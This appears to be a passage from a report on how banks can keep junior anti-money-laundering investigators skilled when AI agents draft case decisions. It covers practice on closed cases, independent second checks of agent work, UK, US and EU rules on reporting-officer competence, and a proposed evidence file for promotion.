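Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who answered what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from the group that got no questions. One of the paper's statistical models reverses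 both the groups' order on accuracy and which tasks were harder, so the researchers may have coded its results backwards.

Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, although they did worse with them. A bank that chose its prompts by asking juniors which they preferred could easily pick the wrong ones.

For the phone shop, a question about assumptions might be "what else should have risen if a second branch had opened?" This points towards card takings and rent without giving the answer. But an agent that had overlooked the card takings might not produce this question, so a senior investigator should write at least some of the questions. The extra effort is small compared with working a whole case by hand, but the benefit is also less certain.

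### Who gives feedback, and how soon

The best person to give feedback is a senior investigator who has worked the case without the agent. They should comment on the reasoning as well as the decision, because a junior can reach the right decision for a bad reason. With closed cases, the senior can give this feedback the same day, while the junior still remembers why one explanation seemed better than another.

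The dermatology students in Choi and colleagues' study got immediate feedback, as did the participants in Wu and colleagues' experiment, who saw the correct solution after every puzzle. In a session of about an hour, the 75 puzzle participants who never asked the AI for help went from placing about 2.0 objects correctly per minute to 3.9. Neither study isolated the effect of feedback speed, and the right answer is less certain in a bank case than in a puzzle. Still, closed cases can give juniors much faster feedback than ordinary work does.

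The main drawback is the senior staff time required. At 15 minutes a case, reviewing 20 cases takes five hours. A bank could reduce this by showing each junior an expert's narrative after they submit their own, as one medical training programme did with case summaries. The senior would then discuss only the important differences.

### When to reduce or restore support

A beginner may need hints, a list of useful records and a senior colleague nearby. The bank can remove these supports one at a time as the junior improves at a particular type of case, and restore them if the junior starts missing errors. Riva and colleagues propose a similar approach to AI advice, which they say still needs testing. Only people below a preset level of competence would have to form an independent judgement first, which would spare capable staff the delay.

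The decision should rest on work done without the agent. Wu and colleagues used people's performance during the AI phase to predict how they would do alone afterwards. The predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for those who had not.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that missing a planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A break might be reasonable after one miss, but one miss is weak evidence about an analyst's skill, so a bank should look at several results before it puts a junior analyst back on supervised practice.

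### One closed case a week for 20 juniors

Suppose a bank has 20 juniors, and each builds one closed case from scratch every week. If this takes each junior 2.5 hours longer than reviewing a draft, the bank needs 50 extra hours of work a week, or about 1.3 full-time posts. Feedback adds five hours of senior time. If two experienced investigators also spend 2.5 hours each preparing a case that all the juniors can use, the total is 60 hours, or 1.5 posts.

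If a bank did not hire anyone to cover the juniors' 50 hours, it would review about 188 fewer drafts a week, assuming 16 minutes per draft. That is 6 percent of the 3,000 that 20 people can review.

Over four weeks, the juniors could work on an alert the agent wrongly closed, one it rightly closed, one that deserved escalation, and a variation on an earlier case, such as one where the phone shop's card takings rise along with its cash. *Ensuring Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Asoodar and colleagues, 2026) combined varied cases with demonstrations by a cancer specialist and what-if discussions to help 21 medical students apply what they had learned to new patients. The study was small and exploratory, so it is more useful as a source of ideas than as proof that the method works.

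Each junior would build about 45 cases a year by hand and review nearly 7,000 drafts. Nobody knows whether that is enough practice. It may not be, since the long-haul pilots flew less accurately even though they made more landings than the US minimum. The bank would have to repeat its test of unaided skill to find out.

### How practice schemes fail

Practice is easy to postpone when alerts pile up, because nobody outside the team notices a missed exercise. A bank can tell this is happening if practice hours fall in the same weeks that the backlog grows. Juniors may also rely on the agent most in those weeks. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimate and then saw an AI's. Their final answers gave a weight of 0.57 to their own estimate and 0.41 to the AI's, but under time pressure the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. A bank can protect practice by staffing it as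 part of the normal workload and making up any missed practice cases within the quarter.

Juniors may also read the draft before writing their supposedly independent view. In Everett and colleagues' trial, six of the 43 doctors who were supposed to answer first did not fully follow the instructions, even with a researcher running the session. At a bank, the signs would be first decisions that almost always match the agent's, notes that borrow its wording, or views recorded before the junior has opened any records. Software can hold back the draft until the junior submits a view, but the junior can still type "looks fine" to unlock it.

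*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) uses a simple model to show that a rational person may accept an AI's answer even when their own would be more accurate, because working it out takes effort. A junior analyst who would be right 80 percent of the time alone might accept the draft of an agent that is right 75 percent of the time if the extra five points are not worth the work. The paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions. A bank that tried this would have to tie the bonus to careful reasoning, since paying for every independent decision would also reward guesses.

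Performance targets can discourage juniors from practising. Managers have traditionally judged investigators by case volume and speed, according to NICE Actimize's *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Investigations* (2026), and under such targets time spent practising counts against a junior. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping targets that discourage scrutiny and suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. They warn, however, that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to game the measures.

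A practice scheme can also run as planned and teach little because the exercises are too easy. Trainers tend to pick tidy cases with one clear flaw, while real files often have missing records and several half-plausible explanations. If practice scores rise but juniors catch no more of the errors planted in their normal queue, the practice cases are probably too easy or too familiar.

Managers may report hours of practice because they are easier to count than skill. A dashboard could show that all 20 juniors completed their weekly case even though half still could not explain where a phone shop's money came from. Deliberate practice continues until each junior meets a fixed standard, so some would need two cases a week and others fewer than one.

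### Paying for a second check instead

A bank could instead spend the same 50 hours checking real decisions a second time. A second reviewer who finds a wrongly closed alert can reopen it immediately. Practice on closed cases catches no errors in current work, and nobody has shown that one case a week will help juniors catch more errors next year.

A hypothetical example shows how much practice would have to improve juniors' reviewing to match the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 weekly drafts are wrong and juniors catch half of them, leaving 150 errors among roughly 2,850 approved drafts. In 50 hours, a second reviewer could read 188 approved drafts. If these were chosen at random, they would contain about ten errors, and a reviewer who caught half would find five. Practice would match that if it raised the share of errors juniors catch from 50 to just under 52 percent.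 But if the bank could pick out drafts that were four times as likely to be wrong, the second reviewer would find 20 errors, and juniors would need to catch almost 57 percent.

The second check works best if it is independent. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person settles the case if they disagree. The paper reanalysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The method was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received AI advice, and it was more accurate in all ten datasets. The least accurate people gained most when a highly accurate person broke the tie, which is an argument for giving that job to senior investigators.

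The method's advantage depends on how often the AI is right, which matters for banks. The method did 10.4 points better than giving people advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points worse when the AI was wrong. The AIs in these datasets were right 77 percent of the time. If the same differences held for an agent that was right 65 percent of the time, the advantage would shrink to about 2.6 points (0.65 × 10.4 − 0.35 × 11.9). The method also did worse than some forms of explained AI advice on a task where people alone were barely better than chance, as Ogbeide and colleagues' bank staff were. Berger and colleagues calculated their results from existing data and did not test the method in a workplace.

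Checking the agent also requires people who can judge a case without it, so a bank could combine the check with practice. Each of the 20 juniors could build one live alert a week from scratch while the agent worked on it separately, and a senior could review the cases where they disagreed. In Berger and colleagues' data, the person and the AI disagreed in roughly 20 to 49 percent of cases, which would mean four to ten alerts a week for the senior. The juniors would get practice and the bank would get an independent check on its agent, for about the same 50 hours plus the senior's time.

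This would cover fewer than one in a hundred alerts, so it would catch few errors directly. It would also miss any mistake that the junior and the agent both made, and the junior would take their agreement as a sign that both were right. Closed cases avoid that problem to the extent that their agreed answers are correct, which is a reason to keep using them for beginners.

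## Deciding who is ready to be a senior investigator or reporting officer

A bank that has tested its junior investigators and kept them in practice still has to decide whom to promote. A senior investigator's mistakes do more harm because fewer people check their decisions. In Britain, a money laundering reporting officer (MLRO) who wrongly fails to report a suspicion can go to prison.

### What the reporting officer has to judge

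British rules divide the reporting officer's job into two posts. The FCA handbook's *SYSC 6.3 Financial crime* requires firms to appoint a money laundering reporting officer (MLRO) who oversees their controls against laundering. Separate regulations require a nominated officer, who receives suspicions from colleagues and decides whether to report them to the authorities. The FCA expects that one person can hold both posts.

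The nominated officer can be prosecuted personally under section 331 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, which applies once a colleague has reported a suspicion internally. The officer must tell the National Crime Agency as soon as practicable if they know or suspect that someone is laundering money, or have "reasonable grounds for knowing or suspecting" it. Failing to do so is an offence if the information came from the colleague's report and could help to identify the launderer or find the money. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, a fine or both, according to Britain's Gambling Commission.

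The words "reasonable grounds" mean that honesty is not a complete defence. Suppose the officer receives the phone shop's case with a draft that recommends no report, and the attached bank statements show flat card takings and payments to a company the owner controls. An officer who reads only the draft may sincerely suspect nothing, but the file contains grounds for suspicion. The Act allows for a "reasonable excuse", but trusting the draft would probably be a weak one. If the officer had never received the statements, the offence would be harder to prove, but the laundering would still go unreported.

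An alert that a junior wrongly closes never reaches the nominated officer, so section 331 does not apply to it, but the MLRO is still responsible for the controls that failed to catch the mistake. Under the industry guidance in JMLSG (2026), which the FCA takes into account, the MLRO must make sure the firm monitors its controls effectively, and they keep ultimate responsibility for any oversight they delegate. An MLRO therefore has a personal reason to find out whether junior analysts can spot a bad draft.

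Section 331 punishes only a failure to report, which gives a nervous officer a reason to report anything doubtful. An innocent customer may then come under suspicion, and the police receive another report of little use. A good officer must also be able to defend a decision not to report.

In the United States, the bank's board chooses the Bank Secrecy Act officer. FFIEC's *Assessing the BSA/AML Compliance Program* tells examiners to confirm that the officer is qualified. Officers show competence by knowing the law, running the compliance programme well and understanding the bank's risks. These are mostly management skills. Someone could have all of them and still not see, when reviewing a case, why a second branch doesn't explain a phone shop's cash.

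### How a candidate wins approval

The FCA must approve each MLRO before they take up the post. Under its *FIT 2.2 Competence and capability*, the FCA considers whether candidates have shown through experience and training that they are suitable. The FCA's *Heads of compliance and MLROs* adds that their skills should match the firm's size and the harm it could cause.

Applicants do not need to have been an MLRO before. Deputy MLROs have applied successfully, and courses with an examination are better evidence of knowledge than courses without one, according to what appear to be the FCA's detailed criteria, reproduced by the compliance consultancy Comsure. Ocorian, which helps firms with applications, says the FCA may also interview applicants to test the experience they claim.

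Drafting agents make claims of experience harder to interpret. Two deputies' CVs might look identical, each showing six years in investigations, even if one deputy spent that time building cases and the other spent it approving agents' drafts. An interviewer could tell them apart by giving each a set of bank statements and asking what they would check next.

The FCA may also make its decision after the person has started the job. When a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, a firm now has 12 weeks to submit an application for the replacement, who can do the job in the meantime. According to Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6*, this change took effect on 24 April 2026, and firms previously had to obtain approval within the 12 weeks. The FCA then aims to decide within two months. A deputy could therefore be making reporting decisions for almost five months when only the bank has judged them fit to do so.

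### Whether the rules protect investigative skill

The main rules differ in what they ask and in how settled they are:

| Rule | State in December 2026 | What it asks about competence |
|---|---|---|
| FCA approval of MLROs | In force | Suitability shown by experience and training |
| Yearly fitness checks by UK firms | In force, with changes planned | Continuing fitness, which the firm assesses |
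| US programme rules | In force, with a replacement proposed | A qualified officer and continuing staff training |
| EU Regulation 2024/1624 on money laundering | Applies from 10 July 2027 | Regular assessment of staff skills |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Probably do not cover drafting agents | Competent, trained people to oversee high-risk AI |

None of these rules covers how investigators should stay competent once an agent does the routine work, and none sets a minimum amount of practice like the one nuclear reactor operators must meet.

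British firms must reassess their senior managers at least once a year, and the review typically includes a manager's opinion of whether the person is still capable, according to *The FCA Fit & Proper Test*, a guide by the recruiter FD Capital. A bank could add a test done without AI to that review, but British policy is moving towards lighter checks. For less senior staff in roles that could cause serious harm, the FCA now lets firms make the yearly check part of an ordinary appraisal and confirm the result by email.

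HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) goes further, with a plan to remove the yearly check on those less senior staff from legislation and let regulators design a replacement. The government also wants fewer senior posts to need approval in advance, and the regulators would decide which. Both changes need an Act of Parliament. Several firms told the Treasury that the certificate had become a formality. If they are right, abolishing it would lose little, but testing whether people can still do the work would require a different kind of check.

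The American replacement, which FinCEN proposed in April 2026, would require an officer who is qualified and not overburdened with other duties. Banks would decide what training to give and how often, based on their risks and each person's role. FinCEN encourages them to consider generative AI and says that responsible experiments alone will not expose them to enforcement. If a bank's programme is properly designed, regulators would take serious action only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described these changes as proposals on 26 October, and reported that the Federal Reserve had proposed a matching rule in July.

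A gradual loss of skill would be hard to present as a systemic failure until important cases had gone wrong. But one of FinCEN's examples of failure is ignoring warnings about a seriously deficient programme. The proposal could therefore discourage banks from measuring their reviewers' detection rates, because a bank that measured a steep fall and did nothing would have such a warning on file.

The EU's 2024 regulation comes closest to requiring that staff keep their skills. Banks will have to assess people's skills, knowledge and expertise before they start this work and regularly afterwards. But a bank could probably comply by giving staff a quiz on the law, which would not test whether they can still investigate.

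The AI Act's rules on human oversight probably have limited relevance here, because they apply to high-risk systems and a drafting agent would not normally count as one. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not a bank's investigations of money laundering. As Gan and Gan summarise the rules, Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias, and Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not say how those people stay competent when AI does the routine work. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone them to December 2027.

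Supervisors also influence banks through speeches and enforcement. McLaughlin (2026), in *AML Workforce Transformation*, says the FCA has repeatedly stressed the need for teams that understand data and can govern advanced analytics. He also says authorities in Singapore and Australia have traced enforcement cases to weaknesses in talent and governance. McLaughlin works for Fenergo, which sells compliance software. Even if he is right, understanding how a model works is a different skill from judging whether a customer's activity makes sense, such as knowing that a busier phone shop should be buying more screens.

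### Where the next seniors will come from

WorkFusion, which sells AI agents for compliance work, expects banks to need a small group of experts instead of the traditional pyramid of staff. FinTech Global's *How AI is reshaping financial crime compliance work* reports the company's view that the entry-level route is "becoming obsolete" and that banks should hire people who can already supervise AI and handle difficult escalations. RegTech Analyst's *AI and the end of level 1 compliance roles*, based on the same WorkFusion post, says that banks can no longer depend on juniors to become investigators. WorkFusion has a commercial interest in this prediction because its product replaces juniors, and the prediction leaves open who will train the experts.

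Others favour hiring people who learned the work elsewhere. McLaughlin, whose own career includes law enforcement, says people with extensive investigative backgrounds are in demand. FD Capital, a recruiter that earns money when banks hire from outside, offers in *MLRO* to find them an officer "Who Has Done the Role Before".

A good argument for hiring former police investigators is that they may have better judgement, because they have seen arrests, confessions and trials and so got some of the feedback that bank staff lack. But they are used to gathering proof for a court, while a bank has to act on suspicion. Ogbeide and colleagues tested only bank staff and students, so their experiment does not show whether police would have done better.

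The case for promoting juniors comes mostly from consultancies that advise banks on reorganising their work. McKinsey would train analysts to coach and prompt agents. Deloitte wants banks to keep people who understand the manual process, because they are often best placed to supervise its replacement. It also says it is unclear where future leaders will learn judgement if junior jobs disappear. Promotion gives a bank senior staff who already know its customers and systems. But if they have only ever supervised agents, they may struggle with the cases the software gets wrong, even if they run it well.

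One bank can avoid this problem by paying more to replace a departing senior investigator with one from a competitor. The competitor then has a vacancy, and the number of experienced investigators in the industry has not changed.

Hiring increases the industry's total number of senior investigators only when the recruits come from outside banking. If ten banks have 12 senior investigators each, and 10 percent of the 120 leave the profession every year, the banks need 12 replacements in the first year. If the police and other outside employers can supply only five a year, the total falls to about 91 after five years and eventually settles at 50, when five leave and five arrive each year. Higher pay might attract more police officers, but it would also take investigators away from the agencies that are supposed to act on the banks' reports.

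In this example, WorkFusion's small group of experts could last without promoting juniors, but only if each bank could manage with five seniors instead of 12. This might be possible if agents resolved most difficult cases correctly. Until banks have evidence of that, it would be risky to stop training juniors, because if five seniors turned out to be too few, training more would take years.

### A proposed promotion file

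Whichever route a candidate takes, the bank needs better evidence than years of service and the quality of narratives that an agent helped write. The following file illustrates a proposal, and its figures are invented. It describes a junior analyst who has applied to become a senior investigator after three years of weekly practice cases.

| Part of the file | Example entry | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
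| Cases built alone | 135 cases: 45 closed files, then 90 live alerts | Easy cases can inflate the total |
| Test without the agent | Caught 68 of 100 planted errors and wrongly flagged 10 of 100 sound cases | The first figure could be off by about nine points either way |
| Disagreements with the agent | 27 of the 90 live alerts; a senior sided with the candidate on 17, with the agent on 8, and could not decide on 2 | The senior may be wrong |
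| Defended decision | A written decision on a complex case, followed by an hour of questions | Confident speakers may do too well |

The list of cases should show what kinds the candidate has worked on and how recently. An analyst with 100 cases about small shops and two about trading companies is not ready to investigate trading companies alone. The file should also include a few complete narratives with the seniors' comments, so the people deciding can see whether the candidate stopped repeating mistakes.

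The bank should compare the candidate's test result with its current seniors' results on cases of similar difficulty. If the seniors catch 74 errors on average and wrongly flag nine sound cases, the candidate may be just as good, and the difference in scores would be a poor reason to refuse promotion. The file should also show how the candidate performs when given a draft. Someone who investigates well alone but defers to a plausible draft needs help with that before taking on escalated cases.

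The senior who settles disagreements between the candidate and the agent should see both conclusions without knowing which came from the agent. If the senior were choosing at random, they would side with the candidate in at least 17 of the 25 decided cases about one time in 19, so this record is encouraging but far from conclusive. A weak agent makes any candidate look good, so the bank should compare candidates who worked against the same version. If an outcome later becomes known, perhaps because the police ask about a customer, the bank should add it to the file even if it shows that the senior was wrong.

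For the last part, the candidate gets every record the bank held on a complex case, but no draft, and has a day to write a decision. Two seniors mark it before they meet the candidate, so that speaking well can't make up for weak reasoning. They then ask which explanation the candidate thought was second most likely, what evidence would change the decision and which records are missing. Halfway through the interview, they introduce new evidence, such as a lease for the phone shop's second branch in somebody else's name, and see whether the candidate reconsiders.

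A candidate for MLRO should defend two decisions, one to report and one not to, and explain whether each file contains reasonable grounds for suspicion. The candidate should also explain how the bank would discover that its juniors were closing the wrong alerts. Deloitte warns that senior managers who cannot describe how a system escalates cases will struggle to show that they control it.

The bank could promote the analyst in stages. They could start with retail businesses, while another senior investigator checks a sample of their closures for six months, and take on trading companies later. The bank could also give outside recruits the same test and complex case in their first months, because a police career or a previous MLRO post does not prove that someone can find the flaw in an agent's draft. Candidates should be able to read their own files and challenge the marking, especially where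 the "right" answer is only another investigator's opinion.

No published study appears to have tested whether a file like this predicts who will do well. A bank could compare its candidates' results with the errors that independent reviewers later find in their work as seniors. With only two or three promotions a year, one bank would need most of a decade to collect enough results, so several banks would have to pool theirs.
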